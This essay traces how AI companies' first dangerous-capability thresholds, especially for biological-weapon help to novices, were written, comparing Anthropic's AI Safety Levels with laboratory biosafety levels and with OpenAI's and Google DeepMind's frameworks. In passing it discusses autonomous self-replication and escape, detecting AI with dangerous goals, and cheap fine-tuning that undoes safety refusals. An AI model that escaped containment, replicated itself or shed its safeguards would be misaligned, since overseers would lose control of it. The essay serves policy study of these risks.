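Karnofsky justifies the requirement for difficult safeguards by arguing that a company can apply an easy remedy as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible, so it needs to commit in advance only when the remedy is expensive or takes years to prepare.

He applied the criteria to four areas. The table covers his main conclusions, leaving out a separate biological threshold for help to state programmes.

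| | Help for non-experts with chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattack | Persuasion | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger scenario | The model takes the place of an expert adviser | Weaker states match the best attackers, or attackers find flaws faster than defenders can fix them | Cheap, effective persuasion distorts elections | Automated research speeds up AI progress and multiplies other dangers |
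| Safeguards | Reliable refusals and secure weights | Similar, but strong enough to resist states | Unclear, and wide access might be the best remedy | Security against states and a plan for detecting AI with dangerous goals |
| Possible damage | Trillions of dollars | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Hard to quantify | Potentially extreme, but speculative |
| Hardest practical test | Novices try safe laboratory tasks with and without the model | Experts attack organisations that have agreed to it | Trials measure the cost of changing a vote | The model attempts the work of AI researchers |
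| Could it come soon? | Yes, if advice given remotely is enough | Yes, since finding software flaws suits language models | Unclear for extreme persuasion | Yes, since developers are pursuing it |

Biology is a strong candidate for a threshold mainly because of the possible damage. Karnofsky's primer cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic would reduce economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024, which is 138 times his higher threshold of $100 billion. In principle, he wanted safeguards to prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of another loss that size is almost $14 billion in expected damage, enough to justify very expensive precautions.

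The worst cyberattack Karnofsky gave a cost for, NotPetya in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage. He thought AI could plausibly cause such losses every year, but that defenders could also use the same models to find and fix flaws. He thought the case for both of his cyber thresholds was probably weaker than the case for some of the others. That ranking was based on damage rather than timing, and AI's hacking abilities were the first to jump, with the Mythos model.

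Persuasion does worst because it isn't clear what a company should do about it. If developers forbid political persuasion, rule-breakers may gain an advantage, and if they allow it, wealth may buy more political power. OpenAI included persuasion in its 2023 framework but later removed it and now handles it through other policies, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

After biology, AI research has the strongest case for a capability threshold. Karnofsky estimated that the leading teams had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and that a model able to replace them could do the work of hundreds of thousands more. The resulting dangers could be worse than any pandemic, but nothing like them has ever happened. Deadly pandemics have happened many times, so a company can justify a costly biological safeguard to people who doubt the more speculative dangers of AI.

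But Covid's cost doesn't show how much damage a novice with a chatbot could do. Michael Montague, whose argument about untested agents appears above, would say that a lone attacker is very unlikely to cause anything on that scale. Karnofsky partly addresses this by limiting his threshold to weapons that could plausibly be catastrophic. OpenAI's "high" level has no such condition, so it may cover attacks that would be terrible but far too small to meet Karnofsky's damage criterion.

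Biological risk also suits a rule that requires precautions before harm occurs. Karnofsky thought if-then commitments worked best where prevention is feasible and important, and poorly for harms that build up through many small incidents. Banks can improve their defences after the first cases of AI-assisted fraud, but waiting for the first AI-assisted pandemic before acting would be much worse.

### A threshold with numbers, and how to test it

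The biological threshold in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer is more exact than the companies' thresholds. The hypothetical attacker probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep relevant expertise. A model crosses the threshold if its advice gives this person a substantial chance, "for instance, greater than 10 percent", of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

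That wording replaces "meaningfully improved" with a claim that a test could contradict. For example, in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5% of novices with AI succeeded, which is below Karnofsky's illustrative figure, and their task was easier than making a weapon. His wording still doesn't specify how many people would try, which determines whether a 10% chance of success is far too high.

Karnofsky warned that most existing tests were much easier than the tasks they were meant to represent. A model that cannot answer questions about dangerous biology almost certainly cannot guide a novice through making a weapon, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score leaves largely open whether the model could do so. He wanted companies to know in advance what the hardest practical test would be, and to treat a model that passed it as possibly dangerous, since no better test would be available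 to show that it was safe.

Karnofsky also described a way to test the scenario without any AI. Researchers would let some novices text with a human expert, give others no expert, and compare how far each group got with safe laboratory tasks. This would check the assumption about remote advice that the academic papers had left untested. He reported that such experiments were under way but that their details were not public, so the companies had adopted their thresholds before anyone had published results.

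### Why the criteria don't prove how biology was chosen

Karnofsky published his criteria 15 months after Anthropic's first policy. He started from four areas that, as far as he knew, covered all the major efforts to set thresholds or design tests for dangerous capabilities. He then discussed danger scenarios with company staff, the American and British AI safety institutes, and specialists. Because he started from the companies' list, he was likely to find good reasons for much of it.

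Karnofsky may have been reasoning in a similar way when he advised on the 2023 post, but the post does not include the criteria. OpenAI had also begun recruiting testers for biological risk in August 2022, before the date METR gives for formulating the rule. Karnofsky therefore explains well why biology belongs in these frameworks, but probably not how it came to be included.

Biology, an example for which ARC Evals had to cite other people, has lasted better than autonomous replication, its own speciality. Karnofsky did not make replication one of his thresholds, and instead used automated AI research as an early sign of several dangers from AI that works independently. Painter says that he too has become more worried about automated research than about replication. OpenAI has since moved replication to a list of research topics that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

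### How much each company took

The strongest evidence of influence comes from Anthropic. In its policy, Anthropic thanks ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration", and in its announcement it credits the group with originating the broader framework that inspired its approach. But the thanks are "particularly regarding evaluations for autonomous capabilities", which is an important qualification given the policy's contents.

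For autonomy, the policy describes a test in detail. Anthropic listed five sample computer tasks, each meant to take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and reaches the warning level if it passes at least half the tasks. Anthropic allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, roughly the cost of an expert's working day, and planned to check the tasks' difficulty with ARC.

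The policy sets no tasks, pass mark or budget for biology. Anthropic left such details to its planned work with biosecurity experts, and wrote that people still disagreed about what increase in risk would be meaningful. Advice from ARC Evals had helped Anthropic turn its concern about autonomy into a provisional number, but nobody had done the same for biology. This difference fits the division of labour in GPT-4's testing.

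Google DeepMind thanked METR, as noted above, for help with the general approach. The company's summary of that approach resembles the 2023 post: identify dangerous levels, detect when a model reaches them, prepare safeguards in advance and involve outsiders where appropriate. But in May 2024 Google DeepMind had defined the levels and listed possible safeguards without deciding which safeguards each level would require. It promised to do that later.

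OpenAI's framework praised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and linked to ARC Evals' post, though OpenAI did not thank ARC Evals for help. *Scaling AI Safely*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the framework as similar in structure to ARC Evals' outline. OpenAI avoided the name "responsible scaling policy" because a model's abilities can rise sharply without a large increase in scale. The difference is mostly in wording, since ARC Evals had defined "scaling" to include better tools, prompts and training methods.

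OpenAI also had its own experience of checking powerful models before release. It and Microsoft already ran a joint Deployment Safety Board that had to approve the release of models above a certain capability level and had reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI said it would use lessons from that review in its framework. The idea of such checks therefore did not come from ARC Evals alone, though the board did not decide whether to train a model.

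METR later advised many companies directly. Painter says these companies often ask which tests can show whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and who could run them. A company that had received a finished biological threshold from METR would have less need to ask. METR later wrote its own biological wording in a template policy that covers help to both non-experts and experts. The template cites an August 2024 comparison of company policies, so METR wrote it after all three companies had published their thresholds, and it could not have been their source.

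### Ties to Anthropic

Christiano inspired Anthropic's scaling policy and then held a formal place in the process for revising it. He was one of the first five trustees named in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, along with RAND's Jason Matheny. Anthropic's board chose the trustees after a year-long search, and the trust would eventually appoint a majority of the directors. Anthropic also required its board to consult the trust before changing the scaling policy.

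He left the trust in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. By then he had led a team at OpenAI, founded the organisation that tested GPT-4, and helped oversee Anthropic.

Karnofsky disclosed at the top of his October 2023 post that he has ties to Anthropic and OpenAI through his marriage. Those ties are a reason to examine his arguments closely, particularly when he recommends a rule that would let both companies continue their work.

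Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on improving general AI beyond the existing state of the art. Christiano thought a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. These public positions do not look like favours to Anthropic. The ties matter more clearly for how to read the acknowledgements, because the ARC Evals that Anthropic thanked was a separate organisation whose main adviser on this subject was also helping to govern Anthropic.

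### The objection that the rule permits scaling

Some critics thought the rule helped companies by making continued development look responsible. Christiano defended it in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023). A commenter there argued that Anthropic could keep scaling unless its own staff and trustees judged the risk of catastrophe too high. The commenter thought the policy assumed that risk management could make further scaling safe and ignored more established methods. If governments adopted such policies as law, companies would in effect have written their own regulations.

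Christiano thought that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold but would still leave a great deal of it. He conceded that people could reasonably object to calling a private company "responsible" if it caused a 1% chance of human extinction, and he was willing to give up the name. He also rejected voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. ARC Evals edited its post on 26 October to make the same point, after readers worried that it seemed to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate global one.

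He defended the policies because he believed that less would probably be done without them, and that published commitments would give lawmakers something to examine and strengthen. He wrote that he would have had "significant reservations" if he had thought the policies would make regulation harder. Karnofsky similarly bet that many more people would agree to pause under stated conditions than to pause at once.

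The complaint that companies judge themselves was well founded for biology in 2023. Christiano praised Anthropic for naming concrete test results that would trigger stronger safeguards, but those results concerned autonomy. A company that has not yet defined dangerous biological help is largely free to decide that its model does not provide it. This is more a reason to demand clearer thresholds and outside checks, which Christiano also wanted, than to have no thresholds.

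ARC Evals' own proposal gives the critics a better argument, because it allows an exception that people now call the escape clause. If a developer believes that other companies' continued scaling poses unacceptable risks, and it has exhausted other ways of preventing them, it may in some scenarios keep scaling too. It must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its work is no longer safe, and keep pressing for government action.

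One dangerous model on the market could weaken every company's commitments on biological thresholds. Once a competitor's model can help novices, a second company can argue that its own model adds little risk. Anthropic had tried to block that reasoning in 2023 by leaving other companies' models out of its baseline, but an escape clause can allow it again. Painter said in 2025 that such questions had become common since the release of DeepSeek, a strong Chinese model. He thought companies still had to decide what pressing for government action would involve, and whether they would have to tell the public exactly why the risk had become so high.

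## What was borrowed from laboratory biosafety levels

ARC Evals left each company to organise its own safeguards. In its first policy, Anthropic organised them into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use. The model for the levels came from biology and Anthropic's first area of work was biological weapons, but one did not necessarily lead to the other.

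### How laboratories came to have four levels

Biosafety levels are four sets of laboratory precautions, each matched to the danger of the organisms handled. Part of the system grew out of a dispute over recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of this research. Scientists met the following year at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether and how to resume it.

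*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most recombinant DNA work go ahead, with containment as strong as the estimated risk required. It described four types of containment and assigned kinds of experiment to each. At the lowest, staff wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. It advised against some experiments because they were too dangerous for the containment then available. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

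Before Asilomar, American health officials had already sorted disease-causing organisms into numbered classes by danger, and Berg and colleagues used those classes to specify some of the experiments that should wait. The government first issued its laboratory manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, in 1984. According to the fourth edition, the booklet on hazard classes supplied the basic format for earlier editions, and the four biosafety levels parallel those in the NIH guidelines. The number four was not inevitable. In the mid-1970s the National Cancer Institute used three levels, and one government safety manual listed 31 combinations of precautions.

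The level for an organism also depends on what the laboratory does with it. Berg and colleagues thought large-scale work was riskier than the same work on a small scale, and wanted stricter containment for it. Risk assessment is the core principle of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) manual, according to the foreword to its sixth edition, because no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

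### What Anthropic kept and what it changed

The table sets the laboratory levels beside Anthropic's levels of September 2023.

| Level | Biosafety level | AI Safety Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisms that do not make healthy adults ill; hand-washing and open benches | Models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program; no special measures |
| 2 | Organisms of moderate risk; trained staff and limited access | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities; refusals, rules against misuse, and security against opportunistic thieves |
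| 3 | Organisms that can spread through the air and may kill; sealed windows and filtered air | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of autonomy; much stronger security and expert testing |
| 4 | Organisms that cause life-threatening disease with no known treatment; sealed cabinets or protective suits | Not yet defined |

In both systems, each level includes all the precautions required at the levels below it. Anthropic probably also borrowed the word "containment", the central term of laboratory biosafety, for its protections against theft and escape. By 2024 it had renamed them security standards.

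The least obvious borrowing is that the level number refers to safety measures. In a laboratory, a biosafety level describes the room and the working practices, and the virus has a separate hazard class. Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-3" likewise meant mainly a set of safety measures, and that "ASL-3 model" was shorthand for a model whose abilities called for those measures. But the main text of the same policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 as kinds of model, so a reader who skipped the footnote would have mistaken the shorthand for the definition.

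In October 2024, Anthropic separated the capability threshold from the "ASL standard", the set of protections a model needs once it reaches the threshold. This brought the policy closer to laboratory practice, which rates organisms and precautions on separate scales. It also allowed a threshold to require stronger security without stronger controls on use, or the reverse.

Anthropic followed another biosafety practice when it first activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The manual's users are supposed to choose stricter precautions when they have too little information to judge a risk. Anthropic explained in *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) that its policy requires the higher standard when a model has reached a threshold or when the company has not established that the model is far enough below it. The policy therefore required the protections for Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic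 had not shown that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic admitted from the start that its higher AI levels cover systems nobody has built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover particular pathogens that exist today. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". It defined only the levels it expected to need soon, and promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

The difference from the modern manual is real, but the difference from Asilomar is much smaller. Berg and colleagues were also setting precautions for things that nobody had yet made, and they expected their first estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive". Their list of experiments to defer also resembles Anthropic's promise to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. Still, they filled in all four levels at once and called the assignments provisional, so every researcher had a complete scale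 to work from, even if parts of it were wrong. Anthropic left the top of its scale blank, which avoided premature detail but allowed the company to write the strictest rules when it was closest to needing them, and so when they would be the greatest burden to it.

The two systems also change in opposite directions. Berg and colleagues wanted protection to be strongest at the beginning and to change as scientists learned more. The NIH relaxed its guidelines over time because the research turned out not to be especially risky. Anthropic started with precautions that suited its existing models and planned to add more as later models became more capable. That works only if its tests detect a dangerous ability in time, whereas a laboratory that starts with too much protection can safely take longer to learn how much it needs.

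### Who had made the comparison before

Anthropic linked to Wikipedia's article on biosafety levels in the sentence that introduced its AI safety levels, but did not say in that passage who had suggested the comparison. At least three earlier documents had connected biosafety standards with AI.

On 26 May 2023, in *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, Karnofsky offered to pay for studies of how other industries set safety standards, hoping to learn how to write them for AI. His list of high-stakes examples began with biosafety and also included nuclear power, chemicals, airlines and drugs. The people he thanked for help or for suggesting standards to study included Daniela Amodei, his wife and the president of Anthropic; Rocco Casagrande, whose firm was then testing Claude; and Jade Leung of OpenAI.

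One of the studies he paid for, *Standards in biosafety & biosecurity* (Hadshar, July 2023), reports the results of about 40 hours' work, including interviews with unnamed biological risk experts. It describes the voluntary manual and the mandatory rules on dangerous organisms, but does not propose levels for AI.

The forum post *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, published between the two, summarised the manual's four levels and suggested that AI regulation could draw on them. Its author, who disclaimed any expertise in biosafety, wondered whether an AI system's ability to copy itself might correspond to an organism's ability to spread, and left it to experts to decide how well such criteria would translate.

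Karnofsky's call is the best lead on where Anthropic got the idea. He discussed safety standards in other industries with Anthropic's president four months before the company published its AI Safety Levels, and he was advising ARC Evals on its proposal during the same period. Casagrande is another possible source. He had co-written a comparison of international guidance for BSL-3 laboratories and was working with Anthropic before it adapted the biosafety levels. But none of these documents mentions AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic credits none of them for the idea. Biosafety levels are also well known, so someone at Anthropic could easily have thought of adapting them independently.

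### Why the ladder does not explain the choice of biology

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both named biological threats, but they graded each danger separately instead of using a scale modeled on biosafety levels. They are unlikely to have copied the list of dangers from Anthropic's policy, because people at all three companies were already working on biological risk months before Anthropic published its scale.

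The content of the biosafety manual also gives little reason to focus on weapons. Hadshar distinguishes biosafety, which protects staff and the public from accidents, from biosecurity, which protects dangerous materials from theft and misuse. Biosafety levels belong to the first. A company that used them to ask what could go wrong with AI would think first of something escaping from the building, which is closer to Anthropic's worry about autonomous models than to a novice asking a chatbot for advice. Anthropic also used the same numbered levels for both dangers, so the numbering did not favour biology over autonomy.

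The influence may have run the other way. A company that had spent months with biosecurity specialists would naturally think of a biological comparison when organising its safeguards. This is plausible, but no document confirms it.

OpenAI's December 2023 framework borrowed a category from biosecurity. Its "critical" level includes a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as one comparable to a "CDC Class A biological agent". The CDC's term is Category A, which covers the agents that pose the greatest risk to national security, for instance because they spread easily or kill many people. Officials use the category to plan for attacks, and it does not specify laboratory precautions.

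Anthropic borrowed a way of matching precautions to danger, while OpenAI borrowed a measure of how bad a biological threat could be. OpenAI's measure bears more directly on where a threshold lies, since it specifies the severity to look for. Hadshar found that biological rules often depend on lists of known organisms, which cannot cover new ones. OpenAI avoided this problem by asking whether a new threat is *comparable* to a listed agent, which let it use the government's category without being limited to the agents on the list.

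### Inspection and accident reports

The analogy suggests more outside control than Anthropic's safety levels had. One commenter on *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, who had worked in BSL-3 laboratories, thought biosafety levels were a good metaphor but objected that the company's policy was only a set of voluntary commitments.

The biosafety manual is voluntary too. The CDC describes it as advisory, and Hadshar wrote in 2023 that a rich American could legally create a dangerous flu strain in a basement, provided the purpose was peaceful. But many laboratories have to follow biosafety standards because the agencies that fund them require it. AI companies that rely on private investment have no comparable funder.

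American law is stricter about a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins, known as select agents. Congress ordered rules on transferring them after a white supremacist obtained plague bacteria by mail order in 1995, and strengthened the rules after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Anyone who works with these agents must register with the government and submit to inspection, according to *Catching bugs*, a paper by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS judged that the programme seemed to have had a positive effect and examined it as a possible model for regulating AI. Anthropic had modelled its ladder on the voluntary manual, which has no inspectors of its own.

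Nobody knows much about how well biosafety rules work, even where they are binding. One expert told Hadshar that the field lacks basic data on outcomes, such as the number of incidents per year of laboratory work, and wanted reporting standards before more guessing about precautions. Hadshar was 90% confident that the evidence behind biological standards is poor. Her interviews took place before Anthropic published its policy, so the criticisms are of biosafety standards and not of Anthropic's version of them. They still weaken the analogy, because a company that cites biosafety levels benefits from the reputation of a system whose specialists cannot say how many accidents it prevents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central registry of incidents and near misses in biological work that uses AI, building on the reporting that the select agent programme already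 requires.

Hadshar also found that voluntary rules can prevent binding ones. The scientists who organised the Asilomar conference did so partly to stop outsiders from regulating their work, and both supporters and critics of the NIH guidelines thought the guidelines had that effect. ARC Evals' rule drew a similar complaint, that companies would write their own regulations. But Paul Berg, one of the Asilomar organisers, believed that commercial firms had followed the guidelines more carefully than universities, even though the firms were free to ignore them. Firms had more money for safety and feared that local residents would shut them down if they broke the rules. AI companies have less reason to fear local residents, because a misused model could harm people anywhere.

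So far, AI companies' safety policies have not prevented legislation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) counts company frameworks among the foundations of new laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic had hoped for something like this. In 2024 it described its policy as a prototype that might inform regulators, and it never claimed that voluntary safety levels could replace a law.

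Anthropic has also added some of what critics said was missing, though mostly under its own control. Its October 2024 policy promised a way for staff to report possible breaches anonymously to the company's responsible scaling officer. That month it also disclosed lapses from its first year, such as finishing one set of tests three days late. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic still selects those reviewers, and it set up the trust itself, whereas laboratory staff who work with select agents do not choose their inspectors.

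The safety levels are no longer central to Anthropic's policy. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the main text around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and moved the levels to an appendix called "Notes on ASLs", where they remained in version 3.4 that July.

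## How staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first thresholds

Anthropic borrowed the numbering of its safeguards from laboratory biosafety, but its staff still had to define what a model must be able to do before the stronger safeguards apply. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wrote their own thresholds. The three are quite different, and Anthropic's doesn't mention biology.

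### Anthropic's general trigger

Anthropic wrote its first threshold for ASL-3, the level above the models it had in September 2023. A model would reach that level if it showed early signs of copying itself and acting without human help, or if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm". In Anthropic's view, access could increase that risk by giving more people a capability that already exists, making an attack cheaper, or making a new method of attack possible.

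Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. A model that could only help someone poison twenty people would therefore have stayed below the threshold, however easy it made the crime.

Anthropic judged a model by what someone could make it do with extra training that cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. Because a little extra training can undo safety training, a model that refused every question about weapons could still count as an ASL-3 model.

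Anthropic compared models with search engines and textbooks, and expected non-state attackers to benefit first. It left state attackers to higher levels, which it had not yet defined. It guessed early on that a model might reach ASL-4 once AI had become the main source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons, or once deploying the model without safeguards could cause millions of deaths.

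Anthropic started with biology. It called bioweapons its "first area of effort" and expected to work on the other CBRN weapons and on cyberattacks in the near future. Its main example of ASL-2 was also biological, a model that gives weapons information no search engine would find, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at that level and saw a real risk that the next generation would go further. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a short summary of the policy, Anthropic again used bioweapons as the example of deliberate misuse and welcomed the British government's support for the policy's approach.

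Anthropic had left the definition of dangerous biological help to its later work with biosecurity experts. If a model triggered a warning test before the safeguards were ready, staff would pause training and examine the model. If they found that the test had been too cautious, they could write a new one, update the policy and continue. That rule is sensible when tests are crude, but it left the practical biological threshold largely to the staff's judgment.

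Anthropic's policy names no authors. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company published, one of them, evidently Dario Amodei, traced the idea to talks with Paul Christiano in late 2022. They first considered capping scaling at some fixed point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. A single cap seemed odd, so they moved to a series of thresholds, with tests and stronger protections at each. They thought rivals would be less likely to adopt a rule that came from one company, so Christiano set out to design it while Anthropic worked on its own version. The speaker remembered writing at least one of many drafts himself.

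He also remembered Anthropic publishing a month or two after Christiano announced the concept. Anthropic actually published a week before ARC Evals' public post, so he may have been thinking of an earlier, private announcement. In the excerpts titled *Anthropic leadership conversation*, Daniela Amodei credits the big ideas to "Dario and Paul and Sam and Jared" and many others. The last two named are evidently her co-founders Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Kaplan conceded that settling tests and thresholds had been surprisingly hard, because there is a wide range in which nobody can tell whether a model is safe.

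None of these recollections mentions biology. They support the view that the general rule came from ARC Evals' advice and Anthropic's founders, and the biological part from the separate project with Gryphon and other specialists.

### OpenAI's four grades of danger

OpenAI gave the job to a new team called Preparedness, which it announced in October 2023. Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the team. DIGIT reported that he had been working full-time at OpenAI for about six months. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the team would run evaluations and write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which became the Preparedness Framework.

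In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a conference talk given nine days before OpenAI published the framework, Madry (2023) described how the company divided its safety work. One team tried to stop people from misusing OpenAI's systems. Another, Superalignment, dealt with the risk of AI systems harming people of their own accord. Preparedness took what remained, "bad people doing bad things with AI", and tracked how that danger changed as models improved. A team with that remit will look first at weapons, hacking and manipulation, although OpenAI also gave it the autonomy category.

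Madry said that the whole company had helped shape OpenAI's framework, or at least the part on who makes decisions. The framework lists no authors. When OpenAI revised it in 2025, the company thanked "internal teams, external researchers and industry peers", again without naming them.

The one good clue to who was involved is that Madry mentioned two members of his team, Todor and Kevin, by first name. A footnote in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Todor Markov, Kevin Liu and Madry among the people behind OpenAI's biological trial of January 2024, so the team finishing the framework was also running the trial that Gryphon helped to design. Under the framework, the same team had to check that the levels were set in the right places and propose changes. Its staff are the most likely source of the line about an introductory biology course, though nobody has said so publicly.

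Company staff had been thinking about dangerous abilities before this. In a comment on *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a former teammate of Beth Barnes and Jade Leung recalled the two discussing tests for such abilities in spring 2022. Leung later helped organise the February 2023 workshop on these tests as an OpenAI employee, and Barnes led ARC Evals. The commenter was unsure who had the idea first, and a recollection in a comment thread is weak evidence. If it is right, part of what ARC Evals later offered companies as outside advice began as a conversation between colleagues.

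OpenAI wrote four levels for CBRN threats, with a reason beside each.

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Little changes |
| Medium | Help existing experts create a known threat | More people could do it, but experts already have the knowledge and a reputation to protect |
| High | Help anyone with basic training create a threat, or let an expert develop a new one | Many more people gain access, and even a weak new threat may be a sign of worse to come |
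| Critical | Help anyone at all create a known threat, let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human | Access is as wide as it can be, and a new threat could kill millions |

The levels depend mostly on how much training the person needs. A model that gives a trained specialist better help with a known weapon is only "medium", and OpenAI's rules allowed it to release models at that level. In September 2024 it rated o1-preview and o1-mini "medium" because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. Helping people with no scientific training, like the students in the MIT classroom exercise, comes under "critical". The non-experts in the academic papers are therefore split between "critical" and "high", the level that covers people who have taken a biology course. In practice, "high" matters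 first.

OpenAI's document is more precise about cyberattacks than about biology. OpenAI suggested that a model reaches "medium" for cyberattacks if it makes skilled attackers more than twice as fast at key tasks, while the CBRN levels contain no number. The two worked examples of how staff would handle a dangerous result concern persuasion and hacking rather than biology.

OpenAI said it separated the categories so that testers could adapt a model to each kind of misuse and see the worst it could do, each category could have its own specialists, and safeguards could be narrower. OpenAI described the list as an attempt to find the fewest "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. These reasons don't justify ranking one category above another.

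Outsiders could contribute evidence, but OpenAI made the decisions internally. The Preparedness team reported monthly to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff. The chief executive or a delegate then decided, and the board could reverse the decision. At Madry's talk, an audience member objected that a group made up only of OpenAI employees had an obvious selection bias. Madry replied that the group existed to guide internal decisions, that outside advice came through other routes, and that he disliked groupthink too.

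A few days earlier, Mądry had said in a statement for a Senate forum that he wanted to move discussion of catastrophe from hypothetical scenarios to measurements (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). OpenAI published its biological levels six weeks before the results of its own trial.

### Google DeepMind's two biological levels

According to Google, its drafters identified the main ways a model could cause harm in each high-risk field, then worked out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause that harm. This produced seven thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels: one for autonomy and two each for biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

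The "bio amateur enablement" level applies to a model that significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats, increasing their ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". Google did not specify the other means. The expert level applies to a model that significantly enables someone with at least a PhD to develop new threats that could lead to "an incident of high severity".

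Google's drafters gave a rationale for each level. They believed that many biological threats were out of reach of non-experts, who lacked knowledge of the harm such threats can do and of how to obtain and misuse them. This summarizes the academic scenario, including its most disputed assumption. For experts, they reasoned that very few biological agents could cause exceptional harm, so a model that helped someone find another, or enhance an existing one, would raise the chance of a very severe attack or accident. Anthropic and OpenAI had not mentioned accidents in their biological thresholds.

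Google left chemical, radiological and nuclear risks out of the first version of its framework. It already tested its models for these risks and said a later version might include them.

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies that named the people who wrote its framework. Google lists eight people who developed it, 26 contributors and seven leaders, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. The company's Frontier Safety Team coordinated the work, according to Dragan and colleagues.

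Seb Farquhar, one of the eight, and Toby Shevlane, one of the contributors, are the first two names on the May 2023 paper on extreme risks. This strengthens the connection between the paper and Google's framework. Previously, the only link was Allan Dafoe. The paper's weapons entry covered help with both known and new weapons, and some of the same people may well have split it in two to make Google's two biological levels.

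Google offered less detail on how it would test these levels. Two months after they were published, Phuong (2024) described the company's main tests for dangerous abilities in a talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*. The tests covered hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation, self-improvement and a model's reasoning about its own situation, but not biology, for which Phuong cited OpenAI's trial. She also said that the existing tests were far too easy to justify drastic action and only roughly matched the dangers they were meant to measure.

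After all three companies had set their thresholds, an audience member asked Phuong where the biological threshold should go. The questioner pointed out that a biology professor could also help someone build a weapon, yet most people would welcome everyone having access to a professor. Phuong answered that wider access to knowledge is usually good but perhaps undesirable when it makes bioweapons easier for undergraduates to make. She hoped better evidence would lead to agreement, and didn't think it was necessarily the companies' job to lead that discussion.

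In *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged the framework weak and unambitious, and repeated another reviewer's observation that it never uses the word "commit". He agreed with its focus on biology, which he thought much scarier than the other CBRN risks because it scales and AI could more easily help with it. He also thought Google's biological levels came very close to OpenAI's "critical". That is partly right for non-experts, who include people with no training, but Google's level requires only that the model help them significantly, while OpenAI's "critical" requires that anyone be able to create the threat.

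### Was biology the first named threshold?

The table sets the three texts side by side.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Access substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | Meaningfully better help towards a CBRN threat ("high") | Significant help in developing a biological threat |
| Person | Non-state attackers first | Anyone with basic training, or an expert | A non-expert, or someone with a PhD or above |
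| Baseline | Search engines and textbooks | Textbooks and search engines | "Other means" |
| Weapons in scope | Any, with biology studied first | All CBRN | Biological only |
| Other thresholds | Autonomy | Cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy | Autonomy, cybersecurity, AI research |
| Named authors | None | None | Eight developers, with leaders and contributors |
| Outsiders thanked for help | ARC Evals | None | METR |

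Biology was the first danger that Anthropic studied in depth and the first for which it promised to define threat models. But its formal trigger covered any catastrophic misuse, and in 2023 the only trigger with a pass mark was the one for autonomy. Anthropic did not give chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons their own threshold until October 2024, five months after Google DeepMind published its biological levels. It was the first company to publish a framework but the last of the three to name these weapons in a threshold.

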